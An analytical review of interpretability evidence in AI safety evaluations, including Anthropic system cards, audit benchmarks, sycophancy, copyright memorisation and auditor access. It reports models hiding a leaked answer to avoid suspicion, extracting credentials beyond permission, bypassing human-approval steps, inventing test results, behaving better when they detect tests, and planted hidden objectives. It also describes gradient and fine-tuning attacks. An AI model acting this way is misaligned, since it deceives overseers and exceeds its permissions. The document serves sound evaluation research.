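This comparison makes the Mythos 5 results less convincing. Anthropic chose 200 scenarios in which models often mentioned a test, and used five control directions. Suppressing the direction for behaving differently under observation clearly reduced mentions of a test and increased misbehaviour, but the controls' effects on misbehaviour were of "comparable or smaller magnitude". Suppressing the monitoring direction increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing mentions of a test. The third direction, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, had no effect beyond the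 noise in the controls.

The direction with the clearest effect is also the hardest to interpret. The prompts used to derive it contrasted an agent that changes its behaviour under observation with one that doesn't, so it may represent deceit or caution as well as recognition of a test. Anthropic accepts that such mixing is probably unavoidable. Outside researchers had found that another of Anthropic's directions, which contrasts a test with a conversation, may also make a model friendlier, and Anthropic saw the same effect in some of its own experiments.

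The changes in behaviour were largest for accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify and for bypassing steps that needed human approval. In the most affected transcripts, the model often identified a concern in its written reasoning but went ahead or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic infers that recognising a test may contribute more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. Rates of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons stayed low with every direction.

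The two cards do not show whether recognition mattered more in one model than in the other, because Anthropic subtracted the directions at a strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview and 0.01 for Mythos 5, and used different scenarios and partly different directions. In both experiments, the steered model only roughly approximates the model in real use, because an ordinary user's request produces different activations from a test with one direction removed. The experiments somewhat support the claim that recognition improves behaviour in tests, but they do not measure how much worse the model will behave after release.

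### Explaining misconduct

Anthropic also used internal evidence to interpret misconduct. During the later training of Mythos Preview, researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which selected sparse-autoencoder features, such as those for deception or unsafe behaviour, were unusually active. An AI model grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

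In one case, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature the researchers had named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. The output was a valid solution, so a test that checked only the result would have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding this workaround might teach the model to ignore restrictions in other situations.

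The researchers sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring revealed, but they did not train the model directly on the feature readings. That could have taught the model to avoid triggering the features without improving its behaviour.

In another case, a user asked Mythos Preview to complete a coding task without the necessary credentials. The model searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. When they moderately strengthened it, the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Both changes reduced the search for credentials, so an evaluator could not have predicted the effect from the feature's name.

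The researchers also looked for causes of destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They cut real transcripts off just before the action and had an earlier version of the model continue them many times, with and without steering. Steering along directions associated with being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Internal states that appear pleasant are therefore not reliable evidence that a model is safe.

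Internal evidence may help distinguish an accident from an intentional act. In another Mythos Preview session, the model had instructions not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model used the answer without saying so and widened the margin of error to look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that the search was accidental but the concealment was intentional. The evidence that the search was accidental is weaker, since a sparse autoencoder may lack the relevant feature. The model's written reasoning discussed how to avoid suspicion, so the evidence for intentional concealment did not depend on features.

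Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's later training. An AI investigator then used the natural language autoencoder to look for differences between the activations and the text in the worrying transcripts. In one, the model was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it stopped after one query and reported that no relevant papers existed. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned an exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Ordinary checks could have caught the poor search, but the descriptions also suggested a cause, which developers could test by changing how the system displays the budget.

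The most thorough analysis of Mythos 5 concerned grader awareness, a model's recognition that something will score its work during training. The researchers studied a different version of the model on coding tasks. They described its activations at 50 random tokens per transcript and had another model judge whether the descriptions referred to a grader. Such references were common in training tasks where the model could easily exploit the grader, and they became more common as training went on. The model rarely mentioned a grader in its text, and a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts. Probes supported the finding, but sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness at all, which illustrates that one method's failure to find something is weak evidence that it is absent.

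The researchers then suppressed the directions linked to graders. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the graders had encouraged these habits. The substance of its code hardly changed. Grader awareness was low in real coding sessions, so the habits might fade outside training. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less frequent but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have influenced the habits.

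In this case, internal evidence revealed a pattern that a text monitor mostly missed, and interventions linked the pattern to behaviour. The behaviour was minor, however, and Anthropic did not change its training in direct response.

For Mythos 5.1, the investigator examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. It found ten patterns, including knowing fabrication and treating the user as having given approval when they had not. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its own test runs. The model could not run code, so the runs must have been invented. The text did not show whether the model had confused a plan with a result or had internally represented the claim as false. The autoencoder's descriptions of those passages referred to a made-up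 experiment, which points to the latter.

Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment. The analysis also can't show how common they are. The researchers chose transcripts that already looked bad and told the investigator to look for mismatches, and the autoencoder's output can include false details. To estimate their frequency, an evaluator would need a random sample of transcripts and an estimate of how often the tool reports a mismatch where none exists.

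### What difference it made to the safety judgement

| Model | Main internal analysis | Role in Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Features in training transcripts; verbalizer and steering for test recognition | Prompted some fixes in training and supported the overall assessment |
| Mythos 5 | Probes throughout most of the later training; three measures of test recognition; steering | Prompted some fixes in training and gave one of four reasons to trust the tests |
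| Sonnet 5 | Probes for test recognition, alongside follow-up ratings | Identified a trend to watch; the risk rating was "very low" |
| Mythos 5.1 | Descriptions of activations in flagged transcripts | Raised no significant concern |
| Mythos 5.2 | Interpretability research, alongside other evidence | Contributed to an assessment of low risk |

Internal evidence mostly supported conclusions that Anthropic also had other reasons to hold. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic remained "fairly confident" that it could detect major problems even though the model often recognised tests. One reason was that suppressing this recognition changed the model's behaviour only to a limited extent. The others were realistic data from Anthropic's own use of Claude, its experience with earlier models, and the possibility that the model would also suspect that a real crisis was a test. When Anthropic raised its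 risk rating in September, it cited the cybersecurity incidents, not a finding from activations.

For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, but rejects its judgement that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated research. Evidence from activations has little bearing on that dispute, which is about how much the model speeds up research inside Anthropic.

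Internal evidence had a more direct effect during training, where a flagged transcript could lead to a repair before release. This use is modest, but it doesn't require the evaluator to prove that a model is safe. Reviewing flagged transcripts may uncover a faulty training task, though false alarms take up some of the reviewers' time.

### Tests in which researchers know the answer

In the system cards, no one knows for certain what a correct reading of the activations would be. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training. The model learned, for example, that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate,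 and it added chocolate where it did not belong. It also concealed its objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it. Greater access helped, but the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the weights, because the successful teams' methods also included searching the training data and testing the model's behaviour.

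*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), compares individual tools more directly. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that the model does not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, to test which tools help it identify the behaviour. Some internal tools helped, but the agent did best with behavioural tools that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to improve the agent's investigations, possibly because the agent ignored or misunderstood the evidence.

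The benchmark tests a different problem from the one in the four-premise argument. A planted political loyalty will show up in the outputs if the investigator finds the right question, so tools that try many prompts have an advantage. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass however many questions the investigator asks. Internal evidence might work better in that case, but *AuditBench* does not establish that. It does show that an evaluator should try a wide range of prompts before concluding that finding a hidden behaviour requires white-box access.

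### How other developers have looked for hidden behaviour

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published less evidence of this kind in 2025. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI looked for deception by having a monitor read the model's written reasoning. The model produces that text, so it is behavioural evidence, and the monitor can miss anything the model leaves out. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tested situational awareness and stealth with tasks scored on the model's outputs.

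Google also uses activations, but the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini detect harmful requests from users, not the model's recognition of a test. Developers can thus use the same technique to answer different questions. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents predate the 2026 Claude cards, so these examples do not establish how the companies' current practices compare.

### From a model's activations to harm

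Even an accurate reading of a model's activations describes only the model. Anthropic describes an audit of Mythos 5.1 that simulated months of conversation with a user who had come to rely on the model for emotional support. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept directing them to a therapist and people in their life. The autoencoder's output described the conversation as a graded exercise, although no one had mentioned grading. This output is a reason to check whether the model would behave as well with a real person.

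But the user was simulated, so no one in the test became dependent or got better. A real person given the same advice might call a therapist, or might find the chatbot so comforting that they never call one. The model's activations could be identical in both cases, so only a study of the people who use it could show which happened.

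## Internal evidence about users and society

Weidinger and colleagues write that human interaction evaluation "always requires human participants", because the evaluator is studying the effects on those people. They also reject simulated participants, which some social scientists have proposed, because they consider the method too new to support responsible decisions about AI. Anthropic's audit with a simulated user would therefore not count as human interaction evaluation.

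Activations could still help with this layer. Researchers can use them to form hypotheses about why a system might affect people, then test those hypotheses with participants. They can also show users explanations based on activations, which may change what those users do.

### What a model infers about its user

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash also gives it clues about their age, education and income. If the model's answer depends on those clues, someone who seems poorly educated could get worse advice than someone else with the same question, and neither would know.

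In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied probes to the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B during conversations to test whether the activations revealed the user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status. The probes scored highly, and the researchers concluded that the model represents its user internally. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined this claim with classifiers given only the text of the same conversations.

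| Attribute | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The classifiers did about as well as the probes, even when they saw only the user's side of the conversation. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations by role-playing users with a given attribute, so the wording may contain stronger clues than real people leave. An evaluator who wants to know what these users revealed could read the text. But the result doesn't show that the model ignores these attributes, since it could be computing them from the same words.

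Inferring users' demographics from real conversations is harder. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on two conversation datasets and found that they beat simple guessing only in some of the models' later stages. For one model and dataset, the probes never beat guessing on education. Asking a model directly also worked poorly. Kimi, a large language model, scored 33.0 on users' education, while always naming the largest group would have scored 59.7. Probes also need an output for users who have revealed nothing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added a "no information" class for this purpose to its probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

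A more useful design compares what a model infers with what it does. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used prompts with personal details such as "I never attended college" or "I'm a college graduate". It measured an internal score for the user's apparent expertise and the reading level of the model's answer. The internal score varied more between demographic groups than the reading level did. Cues about income affected both measures, while the effects of race and gender appeared only in the internal score. The researchers also found that these internal estimates influenced the models' behaviour on other tasks.

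These results can help researchers plan a study of users. They could recruit people with different incomes, have them ask the model about the same problem, and test how well each person understands the answer. For race and gender, the results suggest that reading level is the wrong outcome to measure, so researchers should first find a task where the model's answers differ by race or gender.

### Sycophancy

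Sycophancy is agreement with a user at the expense of truth. One common test asks a model a question, challenges its answer and asks again. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines the rate as:

sycophancy rate = correct first answers that turn wrong after the challenge ÷ all correct first answers

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those answers, its capitulation rate is 25 per cent. This behavioural evidence doesn't show whether the model still represents the correct answer when it gives in. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites an argument from earlier activation-patching work that the correct answer remains inside the model and something else overrides it. If that is right, a product could warn users when a model's answer conflicts with its internal state, and researchers could test whether the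 warning leads to better decisions.

However, sycophancy may not have a single mechanism to monitor. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steered two models with one direction for sycophancy about facts and another for sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the two directions were very similar, and either one could move the sycophancy rate between 63 and 82 per cent. They were less interchangeable in Llama 3.1 8B, where the matching direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points and opinion sycophancy by 59, but swapping the directions reduced these effects to 11 and 19. A monitor built for sycophancy about opinions might therefore miss much of a model's sycophancy about facts.

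Internal and behavioural measures can also indicate different types of sycophancy in the same model. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a model's activations mostly resembled a conflict-avoiding type (84.7 per cent), while its outputs more often resembled a socially agreeable one (54.2 per cent). That difference matters for a user study only if people respond differently to the two types.

Reducing sycophancy could also make a model contradict users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements look different in the activations, but the steering direction it tested did not affect one more than the other. Steering models towards personas marked by doubt and scrutiny may avoid this problem. In a study cited in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"*, this method reduced sycophancy by 68 to 98 per cent as much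 as steering against it directly, and the models stayed accurate when the user was correct. Trials of methods for reducing sycophancy should therefore include participants who start with correct beliefs as well as those who start with false ones.

All these experiments measured models' activations and answers, not people's beliefs. A user may become more confident when a chatbot agrees, or may stop trusting a chatbot that changes its answer so easily.

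### A trial that steered a model and measured people

One large study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), connected a model's internals to outcomes in people. The researchers used steering to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less "relationship-seeking". At the warm end of the scale, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. The researchers created five versions, with steering strengths from −1 to +1, and first checked with 297 people that each increase in strength produced a similar increase in relationship-seeking behaviour.

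They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions, and each person had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes with it every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones after repeated use. Every row except the last uses a scale from 0 to 100.

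| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable effect |

The warmer versions lost much of their appeal, but people still became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points.

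Kirk and colleagues used steering to control how strongly the model showed its assigned manner. They preferred it to written instructions because it allowed small, regular steps and participants could not easily talk the model out of that manner. But they did not use activations to predict how people would respond. To compare their versions with 100 other models, they had GPT-4.1 rate the models' answers, which is behavioural evidence. The median model released in 2025 came out at a strength of about 0.28.

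The results also give two reasons why a probe for relationship-seeking could not replace the participants. Attachment peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, so the probe's highest reading would not have identified the version people became most attached to. The effects also changed over four weeks although the steering strength stayed the same. For example, belief that AI is conscious rose after a month of conversations but not detectably after a single one.

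To find out whether internal measurements add anything, researchers would have to record activations while real people use a model and follow those people over time. They could then test whether the activations predict dependence, mistaken beliefs or poor decisions better than the transcripts do. None of the studies of user representations and sycophancy described above did this. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they changed the activations instead of measuring them.

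### Explanations as interventions

Showing users an explanation is an intervention, because it can change whether they accept an answer. Developers often hope that explanations will reduce overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers from an AI system. Users who read the reasoning might notice a mistake, but the reasoning might also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The experiments conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently and a 2021 study in which some kinds increased overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) separated the effects of three features of a chatbot's answer:

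| Feature | When the answer was correct | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | More reliance | More reliance |
| Links to sources | More reliance, but less than with an explanation | Less reliance |
| Explanation with inconsistencies | Not the main comparison | Less reliance than with a consistent explanation or none |

Explanations made people more trusting in general but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sources did help with this, although *Enhancing Understanding* reports that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the links.

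Whether an explanation does more good than harm also depends on how often the model is right:

net gain = (share of correct answers × rise in their acceptance) − (share of wrong answers × rise in their acceptance)

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct answers by 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by 15. If 90 per cent of the model's answers are correct, the net gain is 9 − 1.5, or 7.5 points. If 60 per cent are correct, the gain is 6 − 6, or zero, and below that accuracy the explanation does harm. An evaluator therefore needs to know the model's accuracy, from capability evaluation, as well as how users respond. This calculation gives equal weight to the harm of accepting a wrong answer and the benefit of accepting a correct one, but in medicine the harm may be much greater.

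These findings do not apply directly to explanations based on activations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* points out that a chatbot's explanation typically gives reasons to think the answer is correct, which are not necessarily the reasons the model gave it. An explanation from inside the model might show a user that the answer depended heavily on their stated opinion, which could make them more cautious. Its technical detail might also impress them and make them less cautious.

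Another proposal is to show people what a model has inferred about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced some of the individual units a model uses to infer a user's gender, for instance from a remark about lifting heavy weights at the gym. It cites earlier arguments that developers have an ethical duty to show users such inferences. A woman who saw that the model had classed her as male could correct it. But the display would rely on a probe or a similar tool, and a false reading could lead her to correct a mistake the model had not made.

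A trial could test whether readings of a model's activations help people judge its answers or merely increase their trust. Researchers would randomly assign people to see an answer alone, an answer with the model's own explanation, or an answer with a reading of the model's activations. They would need to include some wrong answers and some wrong readings to tell the two effects apart.

### Shared errors across models

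A person who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere. These alternatives help less if the models make the same mistakes. Weidinger and colleagues place such "algorithmic monocultures" at the systemic impact layer.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, models would agree a third of the time by chance, but they agreed about 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate ones. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between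 them.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, the share with no interview would be:

0.75 × 0.75 × … (20 times) = 0.3 per cent

In a simulation where each firm used a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, and applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. Shared judgements therefore don't harm everyone, and an evaluator has to state whose outcome matters.

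Other kinds of question produce similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could each cause this. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the items, too few to be the main cause.

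All of this evidence comes from outputs. Kim and colleagues mention research on similar representations in different models as a possible explanation but do not test it. To do so, a researcher would first need to measure the similarity. A common method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs the same texts through two models and records, for each model, which texts produce similar activations. It then compares the two records:

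CKA = match between A and B ÷ √(match of A with itself × match of B with itself)

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations of 23 open-weight models in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. A CKA score of 1 means that both models treat the same texts as similar, and 0 means that their activations have nothing in common. Pairs with more similar activations cooperated better. In a game where one model had to guess a word from the other's one-word hint, correct guesses rose by about 66 per cent from the least to the most similar pairs. However, similar pairs wrote stories and poems that were less original. This shows that internal similarity can predict how models behave together, but Potter and colleagues did not measure whether similar models make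 the same errors.

Findings of similarity between models call for caution because they can depend on the measure used. *ReSi* (2024) tested 24 similarity measures and found that none did well on every task. CKA ranked best overall for language models, but in one experiment with BERT, CKA scores had a moderate correlation (0.48) with differences in the models' output probabilities and a correlation close to zero with differences in accuracy. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined the idea that more capable models come to represent the world in the same way. After correcting the measures, it found little evidence of this in the overall structure of activations, though the items represented as close neighbours did become more alike across models.

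To make internal similarity a useful warning sign of shared errors, researchers would need errors and activations from the same models on the same questions. They would have to control for accuracy, shared developers and hard questions, then predict shared errors in models they had not yet examined. Those predictions would also have to be more accurate than predictions based on outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) already offers an output-based method that needs no access to weights and adjusts for questions on which models generally tend to pick the same wrong answer.

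Even a good prediction would not measure harm to society. For hiring, an evaluator would also need to know which employers use which models, how much recruiters rely on the scores, and what happens to the people they reject. The weights could be more useful for the narrower question of whether the Google model or the Writer model derives from the other. The models' answers alone cannot establish this, but an investigator with access to both sets of weights could look for signs of it.

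### Memorised text in copyright disputes

The contents of a model's weights can themselves matter in copyright law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred lawsuits over whether generative AI infringes copyright. If a model's weights legally contain a copy of a book, then making the model, or downloading it to another computer, may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text.

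A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode it, and "extraction" means getting the model to produce that text. Lemley and Cooper explain that researchers usually cannot find a memorised passage by looking at the weights, so they infer memorisation from extraction. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99, it will produce a given passage of 50 tokens about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.90 per token, it will do so about 0.5 per cent of the time. Ordinary prose has many plausible next words, so a model that reliably reproduces a long passage has almost certainly stored it.

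Passage length therefore matters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It criticises a paper which reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. That paper's measure counted matches of only five words, its prompts contained detailed summaries that could reveal the wording, and it had no control for chance matches. Cooper published his objections after people considering lawsuits asked him about using the paper as evidence.

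*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied with the model and the book. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, can reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained long passages from four commercial models, so extraction does not always require public weights.

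Courts have also relied on outputs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, against OpenAI. Simple requests for song lyrics produced them, so the judges found that ChatGPT's models contained copies. They rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. A passage quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reads "it can remain open how memorization works in detail". OpenAI has appealed, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

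In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, a music generator. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, GEMA entered the lyrics, style and title of six well-known songs but no melody, harmony or rhythm, and Suno produced music in which the court recognised the originals. The dispute concerned only the music, so the prompts did not contain the disputed material. Suno said it was considering an appeal.

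In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a London court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, holding that the model was not an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to look at function and find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work. Under that test, a map of where the weights store a text would add little evidence if someone had already extracted the text. If extraction failed, the map might show that the text is present but hard to extract, which would probably not be enough for a court to find a copy.

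Internal evidence might still help with narrower questions, such as whether a developer has removed a song from a model or merely blocked it with a filter. For the dispute as a whole, the parties also need other evidence, such as proof of what the developer used for training. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that questions about training in a case against Google were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. Courts may also ask whether the output replaces sales of the original. Cooper stresses that memorisation and extraction don't determine this, so the parties would need market evidence, such as sales figures and what buyers treat as a substitute.

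### Employment, public trust and energy use

A model's internals can at least plausibly be linked to societal effects involving shared errors and copyright, but no such link is evident for employment, public trust or energy use.

Whether a company replaces translators with a chatbot depends on wages, contracts, customers and how well the chatbot translates. An evaluator can judge the translations from the chatbot's outputs, but needs employment records and surveys of firms to study the other factors. Trust in the news depends on what people see and whom they believe. Weidinger and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues use it. Researchers can study this with surveys and adoption data, but not by examining a feature for "trust" inside a model.

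Energy use does depend partly on the model, since a larger one usually needs more computation for each request. But the evaluator needs the amount of electricity, not the meaning of the activations:

total energy for requests = number of requests × average energy per request

A power meter in the data centre measures electricity use directly. The environmental effect also depends on how the local grid generates that electricity and where the data centre gets its cooling water.

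## Why the frameworks seldom ask for internal evidence

Evaluations of job losses or electricity use can reasonably ignore a model's activations, because measuring those effects doesn't require them. At the capability layer, however, internal evidence bears directly on what a model can do and tends to do. Yet Weidinger and colleagues name no method for collecting it there, and NIST recommends explanation methods in only four of its 212 suggested actions.

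Weidinger and colleagues give no reason for the omission. NIST attributes its selection to the topics its working group covered, not to any view of interpretability. Readers therefore have to infer much of the explanation from the frameworks' text, citations and intended users. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Premises | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
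| Context | Harm depends on who uses a system and how, and a model's internals contain neither | Weidinger and colleagues state the premise about harm; the step to internals is inferred |
| Access | Internal evidence requires white-box access, and most outside evaluators lack it | Weidinger and colleagues mention limits on outside testing; the link to internals is inferred |
| Unsettled methods | A shared framework needs repeatable, comparable results, and internal methods don't yet give them | Weidinger and colleagues call for standard tests; the judgement on internals is inferred |
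| Open standards | A general standard names outcomes and leaves the methods to each organisation | Visible in the way NIST wrote its framework |
| Separate research fields | Authors recommend methods they know, and theirs came from fields that rarely study internals | Inferred from citations |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps to test these explanations because different people wrote it, later and for a narrower set of risks.

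### Harm depends on context

A chatbot's answer about drug doses can be harmless to a pharmacist and dangerous to a confused patient. Weidinger and colleagues describe a "sociotechnical gap" that arises when evaluators examine only technical parts, such as the training data, the architecture and the sampling strategy (the rule for picking each token). Activations are another technical part. If they reveal nothing about the patient, examining them won't close the gap, and evaluators should study users instead.

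The argument also fits the authors' priorities. They had found that most evaluations were already in the capability layer, so recommending another way to study models could have drawn effort away from the layers they wanted to strengthen.

But benchmarks also lack context, so excluding activations for that reason would mean excluding benchmarks too. An MMLU question involves no user, yet Weidinger and colleagues accept such tests because they can give early warning of harm. Evidence from activations that a model is withholding dangerous knowledge could do the same.

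A defender of these frameworks could answer that outputs are closer to harm. The patient reads the answer and never sees the activations, so any harm to the patient passes through an output. This is a good reason to rely on outputs to establish what the model did, but a weaker one for relying on them to predict how it will respond to untested inputs, especially if it may detect that it is being tested. Activations can also capture context, because they will reflect what a real patient typed if the evaluator runs the model on that patient's messages.

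### Outside evaluators lack access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for giving evaluators more access. It reported that, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of leading AI systems could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often still worked this way, though some could also read a model's written reasoning. Time was also limited, as when Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

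Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, manual attacks, attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Gradient-based attacks, interpretability, fine-tuning |
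| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The same analyses, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Reviews of data and methods, better-targeted tests |

They argue that auditors can use only the techniques their access allows, that black-box access rules out some of the techniques that find serious faults, and that developers can allow those techniques without much greater risk of a leak. They conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny should come with more access, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had.

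To support the premise about faults, they describe the limits of black-box audits. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. The auditor also can't test a model separately from its filters, so a refusal may come from either. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based on outputs can mislead, and a language model's own account of its reasoning often doesn't match how it reached its answer. Even when a black-box test finds a fault, it gives the developer little help in locating the cause.

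White-box access allows stronger attacks. In an image classifier, for example, the gradient shows how to change each pixel to cause a mistake:

change in the wrong answer's score ≈ sum over all pixel values of (gradient × change in value)

A picture of 200 by 200 pixels in three colours contains 120,000 values. With white-box access, an auditor can work out how a small change to each value would affect the model's scores in one gradient calculation. An auditor who could see only the scores would need about 120,000 queries to estimate the same gradient by changing one value at a time, although more efficient methods exist. Text is harder to attack because words can't be changed slightly, so attackers use gradients to choose which replacements to try. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this kind of work on models with public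 weights, so outsiders can still do some of this work without access to a closed model's internals.

Auditors can also attack a model's activations directly, since some faults may be easier to trigger that way than through prompts. If the model stays safe under such an attack, Casper and colleagues regard that as stronger assurance than testing inputs alone would give. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no real input that would produce the altered activations.

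Fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes the model may therefore uncover an ability that safety training hid but did not remove.

These techniques strengthen the case for white-box access more than the case for internal evidence. A gradient-based attack uses the model's internals to find an input, and fine-tuning changes the weights, but in both cases the auditor then judges the model's output, so the result is better behavioural evidence. Of the techniques that Casper and colleagues recommend, only interpretability produces findings about the internals themselves, and they call its methods for identifying a model's knowledge and abilities imperfect.

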